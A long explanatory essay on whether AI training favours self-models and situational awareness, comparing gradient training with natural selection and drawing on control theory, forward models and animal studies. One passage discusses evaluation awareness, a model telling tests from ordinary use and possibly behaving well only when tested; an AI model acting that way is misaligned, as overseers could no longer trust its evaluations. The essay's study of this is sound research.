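# Does training favour self-models and situational awareness in AI systems?

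## What self-models and situational awareness are, and how training could produce them

A self-model is an internal state that carries information about the animal or machine it belongs to, and that the animal or machine uses to predict or act. Animals have many kinds of self-models, and biologists and psychologists disagree about what they are for. The same question arises for artificial systems. Large language models, which are networks that learn to predict and produce text, will usually say they are AI models when asked, and some can tell when a developer is testing them. Training, the process that adjusts a network's numerical weights until its outputs score well, produced these abilities, sometimes because developers aimed for them and sometimes without anyone intending it. Researchers disagree about whether training produces self-knowledge because self-knowledge raises the score, and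 if so, under what conditions.

### Kinds of self-knowledge

The term "self-model" covers several abilities. A dog that stops in front of a gap too narrow for it has information about its own body. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a singing cricket, which has information about its own actions and suppresses its response to its own chirps. A reader who notices their mind wandering has information about their own attention. A student who leaves a question blank because a wrong guess would lose marks uses knowledge of their own ignorance, and a smoker who keeps no cigarettes in the house uses knowledge of their own tendencies.

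Self-locating information tells a system which of the things it knows about is itself, and where and when it is. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) borrow an example from analytic philosophy in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He now knows a fair amount about Brad Pitt, but if the story mentions a medicine that Brad Pitt must take every day, he will not look for it, because he does not know that he is the man in the story.

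A system may have some of these abilities without the others. *A multidimensional approach to the self in non-human animals* (2025) describes the self as a set of dimensions that vary by degree and do not require one another. Ants, for example, may have emotion-like states but probably have nothing like reflection, while octopuses use tools skilfully but show little social self-awareness. So a good explanation of one kind of self-knowledge may not explain another. None of this settles whether a system has experiences.

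Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its use of that knowledge. Berglund and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a model to know in technical detail how developers build and test models like it, to be able to recognise which stage of that process it is in, and to hold all this as self-locating knowledge, meaning that it knows these facts apply to itself. A model without self-locating knowledge could know everything about safety tests and still not realise that it was in one. Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use, is the part of situational awareness that worries safety researchers most, because a model that has it could behave well only during tests.

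### Three tests for a self-model

An internal state counts as a self-model if it carries information about the system, the system uses that information, and the state changes when the relevant part of the system changes.

A system can carry information about something without representing it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that if carrying information were enough, a person's heart rate would represent their level of excitement. The same applies to self-models. Each time an old wall thermostat switches the heating on, a small spark pits its metal contacts, so the wear on them carries information about how often it has switched. An engineer could read this from the wear, but the thermostat doesn't use it, so it would be odd to say that the thermostat has a model of its own past.

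The same point holds for a chess program, which has many more internal states. The number of positions in its memory indicates how long it has been searching, but if the program never uses that number, it is like the wear on the contacts. The program might also budget its time using a figure for its own speed, a million positions a second, which the programmer measured once and typed in. This figure is about the program, it is correct, and the program uses it. But on a slower computer the figure would stay the same, so the program would plan searches it couldn't finish and lose on time. A program that timed itself during play would pass all three tests, because its figure would change with its speed.

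Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for a pattern of activity inside a network to represent a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the pattern can get the property wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps close equivalents of the first two conditions but drops the third. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, adds a condition that is more useful for self-knowledge: a model's description of an internal state would change if the state did. A model may correctly call itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) because it learned this from its training data, without inspecting itself. Much of situational awareness may consist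 of facts learned this way, and they can still guide behaviour.

Two tools help to apply the tests to networks: probes and edits to activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the activations. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses the case of Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. A probe could read the state of the board from its activations, but the probe might have relied on information that the network didn't use. Researchers settled this by editing the activations that seemed to encode the board, and the predicted moves changed to fit the edited position. Edits also pick out fewer locations than probes do. In the experiments of *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021),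 only a small number of locations held the information in a way that affected the output.

Steering is one such edit, in which the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations and observes how the model's behaviour changes. This can show that the model uses that direction, but Lindsey cautions about his own experiments that steering puts a model into states unlike any that occur in training or deployment.

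Li and colleagues used these tests together. They placed the same text in a conversation as the model's own message, a user's message or a system instruction, and compared the activations. In 13 of 25 openly available models, the activations for the model's own message were distinct from those for the other two. Only seven of these 13 models could also correctly identify the message as their own when asked, and no model without distinct activations could do so. The researchers then replaced a few coordinates of the distinguishing activations with those from a user's message. In all six models tested, this almost eliminated claims of authorship without changing answers to unrelated questions. Random edits of the same size had less effect, though the gap was narrow at the extremes (random edits changed the rate of claiming authorship by at most 0.15, and the real edit changed it by at least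 0.17).

So the mark carries information and the models use it, but it is less clear whether it tracks what the model actually did. The mark follows the label on the message, and a model will treat text that somebody else wrote as its own if the text is labelled as the model's. The mark is therefore a self-model of a conversational role, and only indirectly of what the model did.

### The stages of training

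A language model goes through several stages of training, and each rewards something different. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents these stages for a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are all public.

Pretraining takes most of the training time, about 47 of the 56 days for the larger Olmo 3 model, including two shorter stages after the main run. The network reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The lower the probability it gave the actual next token, the greater its loss. Gradient descent then shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The Olmo 3 developers did this over up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then over another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge.

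In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still predicts tokens, but it now learns to imitate example responses to requests. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own responses, usually several to each problem, and a program checks whether the answers are right. Training then makes the better-scoring responses more probable and the others less probable. Nobody supplies the wording, so the reasoning before the answer can take any form that leads to right answers. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the larger Olmo 3 thinking model scored 66.2% after SFT, 70.7% after DPO, 72.5% after RLVR and 78.1% after a longer RLVR run. Many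 developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a second network that predicts which response people would prefer.

### Natural selection and gradient training

Theories of animal self-models are about what natural selection favours, so they apply to neural networks only as far as training resembles selection. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out the usual conditions for natural selection: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents. Pretraining has no population, only a single network that changes step by step. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that this is still selection in a wider sense, because the weights vary, settings with low loss last longer than settings with high loss, and each setting resembles the one before. One objection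 is that gradient descent does not vary the weights at random, since the gradient biases every step. Arthur accepts this and compares the process to selective breeding.

Reinforcement learning acts on a population of outputs. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat each pair of prompt and output as an individual whose frequency changes with every update, which lets them apply the Price equation from evolutionary biology. This kind of training can therefore only spread traits that the model's outputs already sometimes show. In their simulation, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, a trait that no action displayed could not increase. If reinforcement learning favours reasoning about oneself, some earlier stage must have produced the first instances.

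Fitch, Allen and Roskies stress in *The Evolutionary Functions of Consciousness* that natural selection acts only on the external effects of cognition. Training likewise scores outputs, so a self-model can raise the score only by improving the network's tokens or actions. It may have little to improve during pretraining, when the network predicts other people's documents. The next token always comes from the document, whatever the network predicted, so the network's own actions have no consequences that it would need to foresee. In reinforcement learning, the network reads what it has just written and has to continue from there, mistakes included. We would therefore expect stronger pressure towards self-models at that stage, at least in long tasks.

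Evolution and gradient descent differ more in the resources they use to assign credit than in the direction of the changes they make. In Lande's equation from quantitative genetics, Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄, the average traits of a population, z̄, move up the gradient of the log of average fitness, W̄, by an amount that depends on the heritable variation G. Gradient descent moves the weights s down the gradient of the loss L in steps of size η (s → s − η∇L). *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proved that mutating a network's weights and selecting among the mutants amounts, for small mutations, to gradient descent with added noise. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) showed that gradient descent with noise of a particular form faithfully simulates an evolving asexual population.

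But evolution has to find the gradient by trial, whereas backpropagation, the algorithm behind gradient descent in neural networks, calculates it directly. Buckman notes in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that this is far more efficient. Pretraining can therefore reward a small improvement in one internal component on a single sentence. Reinforcement learning is coarser because one score often covers a whole response, so useless steps in a correct answer become more likely along with the useful ones.

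An unused structure is also less of a burden to a network than to an animal. Nervous tissue uses energy whether or not it is helpful, whereas a network has a fixed number of weights, and unused ones take no more computation than used ones. The closest equivalent to that energy use is weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, so that those no gradient sustains drift towards zero. It is often weak or absent in the later stages of training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes training runs on a small Olmo 2 model in which weight decay was 0.1 in the last part of pretraining, zero in SFT and DPO, and 0.01 in RLVR. A useless self-model could persist through these stages, so finding one in a network is weaker evidence that it is useful than finding one in an animal would be.

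### Selected, copied or carried along

A trait can become common in training because outputs with it get higher reward or lower loss than outputs without it. This difference is called selection pressure.

A model's talk about itself can also come straight from its training data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that some of Olmo 2's fine-tuning examples mentioned a date cutoff, the point where a model's training data end. These examples were associated with models making up cutoffs for themselves and opening their answers with "As an AI language model", though no task called for such statements. The developers filtered the examples out for two of the models.

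The trait may instead be a by-product that becomes common because it accompanies something that improves performance, without improving performance itself. Soubki and colleagues give the example of the long-tailed widowbird, whose females prefer long-tailed males. They treat the tail as a sign of fitness, not a cause of it. But in the field experiment they cite, males with artificially lengthened tails had more mating success, so selection may well act on the tail itself. Their simulation is a clearer example. Reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, yet a separate trait became more common when it was positively correlated with that quality and less common when it was negatively correlated.

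Berglund and colleagues left two of these possibilities open for situational awareness. A larger model might come to include itself in its picture of the world because this makes the picture more accurate, even if it doesn't help the model predict text. Or the knowledge might help with prediction, in which case training would select for it.

Experiments can tell the routes apart, at least in principle. If training selected a self-model, then removing it should hurt performance on the training task, and networks whose task does not reward it should mostly lack it. Self-knowledge copied from text should match the text, including its errors. A by-product should rise and fall with whatever it accompanies, and removing it should not hurt performance. If it accompanies general ability, more capable models should have more of it. Li and colleagues have a first, mixed result on this. Their models'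 self-recognition showed no relation to scores on a test of graduate-level science, but rose somewhat with the total number of weights. The routes can also follow one another, as when a model learns a habit from text and reinforcement learning later strengthens it because it earns reward.

### Theories from animals

According to each of the main proposals about animals, the self-model serves a particular function. Each proposal therefore predicts that networks will develop a self-model when their training involves that function.

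- An animal's body is part of what it has to control, so good control requires a model of it, an idea that often appeals to the good regulator theorem of control theory.
- A forward model, which predicts the sensory results of one's own action, lets an animal discount sensations that it caused itself and correct a movement before slow feedback arrives.
- An attention schema, a simplified internal description of what one's own attention is doing, helps the brain to direct attention.
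- Keeping track of what one knows lets an animal choose between acting, looking for more information and giving up.
- Introspection, which is access to one's own states or tendencies that does not rest on evidence an outside observer also has, lets individuals tell others what they feel or intend.
- Living among others who predict and judge one's behaviour makes it useful to model oneself as they do.

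## When control requires a model of oneself

The claim that good control requires a model comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Many later writers have taken it to be proved by a theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). If the claim is right, an animal needs a model of its own body, and a trained agent with a body may need one too. But the theorem proves much less than the paper's title suggests. Researchers have since proved stronger theorems, but these concern models of the world, which need not include the agent.

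### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby considered a regulator, such as an air traffic controller or a brain, that acts on a system. The system's state and the regulator's action together determine the outcome. They counted regulation as successful when the outcome varied as little as possible. They measured this variation by the outcome's entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero if the outcome is always the same. They also assumed that the system's states occur with fixed probabilities and that the regulator can respond to the state itself, so the probability of each action in each state describes the regulator completely.

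The proof is short. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. It could make outcomes vary less by more often choosing the action whose outcome is already more common overall, so it wasn't optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it would do just as well using only one of them. So the simplest optimal regulator is a function from states to actions, r = h(s). Conant and Ashby called this function a model of the system, and concluded that a brain, so far as it is an efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

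The usual objection is that a function from states to actions is too little to count as a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, pointed out that a regulator that simply copied its input to its output would qualify. It also sees the system's state directly, so it has nothing to work out. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, noted that the function could even be constant. A heater that always ran at full power would be a "model" of the weather, provided that full power was the best response to every kind of weather. (Entropy is an odd measure of success in any case. A greenhouse that overheats to the same temperature every day, killing all its plants, scores perfectly.)

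One response is to weaken the conclusion. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that an observer can interpret any agent that regulates well as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in a roughly Bayesian way. But the observer doesn't have to interpret the agent this way, and the theorem doesn't show that anything inside the agent corresponds to those beliefs. Since a self-model here means an internal state, the theorem doesn't establish that good regulators have one.

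Wentworth instead strengthened the assumptions. In his version, information arrives in two rounds. The regulator first observes some data X about the system's state S, and can keep only a summary, M. Later it receives more data, Y, which determines what its task is, and it acts on M and Y together. M has to be a real model if four conditions hold:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
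- It has to carry information from the first round to the second.
- Keeping information is costly, so M contains as little as possible.
- The possible tasks are varied enough that whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities for the system's states, at least one task calls for different actions.

A nurse writing a handover note is in this position. The nurse doesn't know which questions will come up overnight, so the note has to cover whatever might matter for any of them. Wentworth proved that the shortest summary that does this is equivalent to P(S|X), the probability distribution over states given the data. He was unsure whether a similar theorem held for regulators with imperfect knowledge that minimise entropy instead of maximising utility, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved one for that case.

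Neural networks don't fully meet these conditions. They may store much more than the minimum, because storing unneeded information has little downside for them. But a network that does well on every task in a varied enough set must store at least the minimum.

### World models with no agent in them

Two theorems from Google DeepMind connect models to performance more directly. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't practise on these patients first. Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all decision tasks of the kind they considered, an agent that makes the best choice after every such change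 must have learned the causal structure of everything that affects its payoff. In the proof, they mixed changes in varying proportions and found where the agent's best choice flipped, which reveals the underlying probabilities. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong.

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision affects the payoff but nothing else in the environment, and that none of the changes they consider alters how the agent decides. They expect that they could drop the first assumption, which they made mainly to simplify the proofs.

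Richens and colleagues then considered agents whose actions do change the world. Their environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the whole state and pursues goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence. It may fail, but its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They proved that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can estimate the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′, with an error of at most

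√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent must try action a in state s many times, and chooses whether to aim for at most r arrivals in s′ or for more than r. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so as r rises it switches from the second goal to the first. The value of r at which it switches shows roughly how often the action leads to s′. For a transition that happens half the time, the choices of an agent that is perfect at 51-step goals give the probability to within 0.1. If the agent is only half as successful as the best possible one, they still give it to within about 0.14.

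An agent that pursues only immediate goals needs no such model, because it has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues tested their method for longer goals on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem assumes won't happen.

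Later work removed some of the restrictions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, so an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average. All these results concern information that an agent's behaviour reveals. They don't show that the agent uses a model to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge.

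The model that Richens and colleagues recover, P(s′|s, a), takes the action as an input. It predicts what will happen if the agent does a, but not whether the agent will do a, and it doesn't describe the agent. The agent's body still affects the probabilities indirectly. For example, how far a robot moves on the command "forward" depends on its motors as well as the floor. But the theorem doesn't require the agent to separate the effect of its motors from that of the floor.

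*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) argues that because an agent is part of its local universe, a sufficiently general model of that universe must represent the agent's own memory, uncertainty and actions. This may be true of a model of everything, but training doesn't require one. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish states that its goals never test. The question is therefore when a task tests for facts about the agent.

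### A robot that has to know its own strength

Consider a robot that moves either one or two squares per command, depending on its strength. It must stop on a target four squares away, and it must choose the number of commands in advance. A strong robot needs two commands and a weak one needs four.

If every robot in training is strong, the network only has to learn to give two commands. Training fixes that number in the weights, and no part of the network needs to represent strength. Like the speed typed into the chess program, the number would stay the same if the robot changed, so the same network in a weak robot would stop two squares short.

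Now suppose that a coin toss sets the robot's strength at the start of each episode. A policy that ignores strength and gives two commands with probability q, and otherwise four, succeeds with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, whatever q is. Any other number of commands always fails. But if the robot can first try one command on a practice strip and then return to the start, a policy can always succeed by giving two commands if the robot moved two squares in the trial and four if it moved one. The start looks the same whether the robot is strong or weak, so the network must keep the result of the trial in its memory. That memory passes all three tests for a self-model.

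Nayebi proved a general version of this. Suppose that in a fraction f of cases, an agent's memory fails to distinguish two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite choices. Suppose also that the right choice succeeds with probability at least ½ + γ and the wrong one with probability at most ½ − γ. Then the agent loses on average at least f × 2γ/(1 + 2γ) of the success it could have had. For the robot that ignores its strength, f is 1 and γ is ½, its maximum, so the loss is one half, as in the example. If a slippery floor made the right number of commands work three times in four and the wrong number once in four, the loss would be a third.

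The mathematics is the same whether the hidden fact is about the agent or about something else. For example, in a theorem from *No Selves, No Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026), the hidden fact is whether a listener takes a one-bit message literally or reverses it. A speaker who can't use the result of a test message succeeds at most half the time, while one who can use it can always succeed. So training favours keeping track of whatever hidden facts change the right action. Sometimes these are facts about the agent, but training doesn't favour self-knowledge as such.

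Tracking a property of oneself, then, improves performance when the property varies, affects the task, and can be inferred in time to act on it. The size of the improvement depends on how common each value of the property is. If 95% of robots were strong, a policy that always gave two commands would succeed 95% of the time, so tracking strength could add at most five percentage points. If each test reduced the chance of success by more than that, training would favour not testing. The pressure towards a self-model can therefore be weak even when the property varies.

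The robot needs to know its strength partly because it has to commit to its commands in advance. If it could check its position after every command, it could just stop when it reached the target. Richens and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, since an agent that keeps looking doesn't need to remember or predict much. Feedback is often an easy substitute for a self-model, but it fails when it arrives too late or a mistake can't be undone.

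Most facts about a language model stay nearly constant from one training episode to the next. Its design doesn't change, and its skill at arithmetic changes slowly as its weights do. Training can build habits that suit these facts, such as using a calculator for long multiplications, without the model representing that it is bad at them. We expect training to favour self-variables for things that differ between episodes, such as which tools the model has, how much room is left for its answer, and what it has already tried. A robot's body can also change in ways that matter, such as when a leg breaks, which is one reason engineers build robots that learn models of their own bodies.

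### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent may also need to know what it will do later. The value of a chess move depends on the moves the same player will make afterwards, which the player can either work out or predict from experience.

AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, works out its own future actions. It has unlimited computing power and considers every program that could be its environment. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that each program takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight and rules out those that conflict with what it has seen so far. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose optimally at every later step.

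AIXI needs no model of itself, because it finds its future actions by calculating the best ones. It also stands outside its environment, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call "dualistic" in *Embedded Agency*. Each environment program receives AIXI's actions as input, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI assumes no event in the environment can overwrite its policy. AIXI also couldn't include itself in its hypotheses, because they are all computable and it is not.

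So an agent can be ideally intelligent, by the standard that Hutter and others use, without a self-model. But this depends on AIXI having unlimited computing power and existing outside the world it acts on. Without either of these, a self-model becomes useful.

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced planning with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps a second set of hypotheses, about its own policy, and updates them by observing its own actions. For each possible action, it estimates the reward it would get if it took that action and then behaved as its self-model predicts. It picks the action with the highest estimate, which is usually a small improvement on what the self-model predicted. That action becomes new data for the self-model, so the predictions improve as well. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form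 (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will follow.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, but they had to assume, roughly, that it isn't much further from optimal after an unusual action than after a usual one. They conjectured that this assumption holds. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls the original assumptions unjustified and avoids them by making the agent occasionally act at random, which allows a proof that it comes close to optimal. Catt and colleagues also compared practical approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

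Some successful trained systems use a similar method. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, searches ahead for good moves, and its developers trained its network to predict the moves that the search selects. The network then guides later searches, which saves computation. Catt and colleagues describe this as self-prediction. The example shows that predicting one's own actions can improve performance. It does not show that training produces self-prediction unprompted, because the developers made it part of the training objective.

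Self-AIXI still doesn't represent itself as part of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that does, using hypotheses about whole universes, each containing both the agent and its environment. The agent predicts its observations and its own actions together, so its actions can be evidence about the world. For example, if another agent is a copy of it, its own choice is evidence of what the copy will choose. This matters most when agents have to predict one another.

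Meulemans and colleagues regard this as an idealised description of agents built on language models, since these agents also use a single network to predict both their observations and their actions. But they point out that developers usually treat the pretrained network only as a starting point for reinforcement learning. The network can predict its own later actions, but ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't require it to use these predictions when it chooses its next action.

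### Keeping a body alive

An environment can also damage or destroy an agent inside it, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that this would make the agent less able to achieve its goals. Animals face this risk constantly, and one influential theory holds that self-models exist mainly to manage it.

Conant and Ashby use a cow's temperature control to show how animals anticipate trouble. If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because its skin senses the cold and its nervous system responds before the blood cools. The response to cooled blood is only a backup. Acting early is useful here, but a simple link from cold skin to heat production would be enough to achieve it. A model becomes more useful when the right response depends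 on several things, such as how much energy the animal has stored and how long the cold will last.

The neuroscientists Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris developed this into a theory of the self in *Being a Beast Machine* (2018). The brain has no direct access to the body's condition, so it has to infer it by predicting signals from the heart, gut, blood vessels and other organs, and correcting the predictions. Seth and Tsakiris argue that the main purpose of these predictions is control, and that accuracy matters only so far as it helps keep the body within survivable limits. On their account, this regulation is the basis of the experience of being a self, and emotions reflect how well it is going.

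They build on the work of Karl Friston. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises his theory of active inference as the idea that organisms minimise "variational free energy" under a model of how their sensations arise. Free energy roughly measures how badly the model predicts those sensations. An organism can reduce it by revising its predictions or by acting to make them come true, for example by shivering when it expects to be warm and isn't. Richens and colleagues quote Friston's remark that an agent does not have a model of its world but is one. This sense of "model" is too loose for the present question, because the shape of a fish's fins would also count as a model of water.

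The robot example suggests why animals would need a model of their bodies. Hunger, temperature and injury vary from hour to hour and affect which action is best, and the nervous system receives evidence about them. A language model has no equivalent, because its weights don't wear out with use and nothing it does within an episode can starve it.

Li and colleagues found that some language models mark and use the authorship of messages. This counts against the broad claim that self-models exist only to keep a body alive, which implies that language models should have none. It doesn't count against Seth and Tsakiris, whose theory is about the experience of selfhood. A more modest version of the theory is that agents develop models of whatever internal conditions they have to regulate. This would also predict self-models in artificial agents, such as a robot that must manage its battery or a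 language model that fails if it runs out of room before it reaches an answer. Nayebi similarly compares the hidden conditions that a capable agent must track to the bodily signals that adjust an animal's behaviour across many tasks.

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014) gave a simulated learning agent internal variables with ideal levels and defined reward as any reduction in the distance from those levels. Food was therefore rewarding only when the agent was hungry. They showed that maximising this reward, with later rewards counting for less, also keeps the internal variables stable. But they built the internal state into the model, so the work doesn't show that training would produce a representation of it.

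Whether training favours a self-model should depend on what the agent can observe. If its inputs include an energy gauge, it only has to respond to the reading and needs no further self-model. If its energy is hidden and it must choose between a distant reward and nearby food, it has to estimate its energy from what it has eaten and how far it has travelled. An experimenter could train the same agent with and without the gauge and use probes to look for an energy estimate. Lowering that estimate inside the network should then make a well-fed agent turn back for food.

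## Predicting and recognising the effects of one's own actions

When an animal moves, its movement changes what it sees, hears and feels. Turning its head, for example, shifts the whole scene across its eyes even though nothing in the room has moved. An animal that couldn't discount such changes would be startled by its own footsteps. Physiologists know in some detail how nervous systems discount them. Language models face a related problem, because every word they generate becomes part of their input.

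### Efference copies and forward models

In 1950 the physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt described experiments with a fly inside a striped drum. When the drum turned, the fly turned with it, a reflex that helps flies hold their course. When the fly turned by itself, the stripes moved across its eyes in much the same way, but it didn't turn back. To test whether the fly switched the reflex off while moving, von Holst and Mittelstaedt twisted its head upside down and fixed it there, which reversed the direction in which the stripes crossed its eyes. If moving switched the reflex off, the twist should have made no difference when the fly turned by itself, but the fly circled continuously.

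They concluded that the nervous system predicts the effect of its own commands:

1. The brain sends a command to the muscles and keeps a copy, called an efference copy.
2. From the copy, it predicts how the movement will change what the senses report.
3. It subtracts this prediction from the actual report.
4. It attributes whatever is left to the world.

The part that makes the prediction is now called a forward model. If x is the state of the body and u is the command, the forward model predicts a sensation ŝ = f(x, u). Subtracting this from the actual sensation s leaves the remainder e = s − ŝ. Suppose you turn your eyes 10 degrees to the right. The image should shift 10 degrees to the left, so if it shifts 12, something in the scene has moved by 2 degrees. When the fly with the twisted head turned by 10 degrees, the image shifted 10 degrees the wrong way, and the remainder was 20 degrees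 instead of zero. The fly reacted as if the drum had moved, and it turned to follow the drum, which produced the same error again.

Some animals use a simpler mechanism than this. A cricket's song reaches more than 100 decibels at its own ears, loud enough to dull its hearing. In 2002 James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig removed one wing from crickets, so that they made the movements of singing without producing sound. The crickets' nervous systems still damped their hearing in time with the missing chirps, so the damping came from the motor command, not the sound. In 2006 Poulet and Hedwig traced it to a single neuron. This neuron signals only that the cricket is singing, without predicting what the song will sound like. It still passes the three tests for a self-model, because it carries information about the cricket's action, the cricket uses that information, and the signal stops when the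 singing stops.

People make more detailed predictions, which is probably why they can't tickle themselves. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert (1999) had people use one hand to move a lever, which made a robot stroke the palm of the other hand. This tickled less than when the robot moved by itself. But delaying the stroke by a fraction of a second or rotating its direction made it tickle more, and larger changes had a larger effect. A simple switch like the cricket's would not produce this pattern, so the brain must have predicted when and in which direction the touch would come.

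Forward models also compensate for slow sensory feedback. Visual feedback takes a tenth of a second or more to influence a movement, and by then a fast-moving hand has travelled several centimetres. Wolpert and colleagues (1995) described how people keep track of a hand they can't see as a prediction followed by a correction, x̂ = x̂₀ + K(s − ŝ). Here x̂ is the estimated position, x̂₀ is the position the forward model predicts, s − ŝ is the difference between actual and predicted sensory feedback, and K sets how much that difference changes the estimate.

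A forward model takes an action and returns a prediction, so it has the same form as the world models that Richens and colleagues recovered from competent agents. It is a self-model because it adapts to changes in the body. People who put on goggles that shift their view sideways miss what they reach for. After a few dozen attempts they reach accurately, and when they take the goggles off they miss in the other direction.

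### Heavy apes and imagined routes

Two theories try to explain how this kind of prediction could lead to a richer sense of self. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and the anthropologist John Cant proposed in 1995 that this sense of self began with heavy animals climbing trees. A small monkey can run along most branches with a few standard movements, because the branches hardly bend. A male orangutan can weigh 80 kilograms or more, so branches sag or snap under it. It has to improvise a way across each gap, and a fall could kill it. Povinelli and Cant argued that such an animal has to think of its own body as one of the objects in the problem, and that this ability evolved in the common ancestor of humans and the other great apes.

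Like the robot that had to commit to several steps in advance, the ape can't learn from a fatal mistake. But its weight changes slowly, so well-tuned habits can work without the ape representing its weight. The theory therefore also depends on the claim that trees are too varied for any set of habits to cover. This is plausible but hard to test in orangutans.

Thomas Hills and Stephen Butterfill's *From foraging to autonoetic consciousness* (2015) starts from planning instead of weight. When a rat pauses at a junction in a maze, cells in its hippocampus (a part of the brain that represents places) fire as if the rat were running down one arm, and then the other. Hills and Butterfill ask what would happen if the rat did this just by blocking its muscles and letting the rest of its brain run as usual. After imagining eating the food in the left arm, it would behave as if the food were gone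 and its hunger satisfied. So a rat that plans by simulation has to keep simulated events separate from real ones. It also has to keep some results of the simulation, such as where food is likely to be, and discard others, such as having eaten it. Hills and Butterfill argue that an animal that treats one stream of events as real is already distinguishing itself from things that are not itself. They call this a primal self, and think it need only last as long as the simulation.

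The animal surely has to separate the two streams, but it is less clear that this amounts to a self. A chess program tries out moves on a copy of the board, so simulated captures never change the real one, and the program doesn't need to represent itself to keep the two apart. An animal whose brain ran its simulations in a separate set of neurons might not need to represent itself either.

### What the mirror test shows

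Povinelli and Cant relied partly on evidence from mirrors. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup gave chimpanzees a mirror for ten days, then anaesthetised them and dyed a spot on the brow and another on the ear, where the animals couldn't see them directly. When the chimpanzees woke and looked in the mirror, they touched the spots, but monkeys did not. As Li and colleagues note, researchers have since reported that elephants, dolphins and magpies pass the test, while most species fail. None of these three is a heavy climber, so if the reports are right, climbing can't be the only route to passing.

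An animal that passes the mirror test can use its reflection as information about its own body, but it may have no richer idea of itself than that. The image moves exactly when the animal does, so a forward model is enough to recognise the body as its own. In 2020, Pablo Lanillos and colleagues built a robot that learned to predict what it would see when it moved, and then used these predictions to tell its own reflection from an identical robot facing it.

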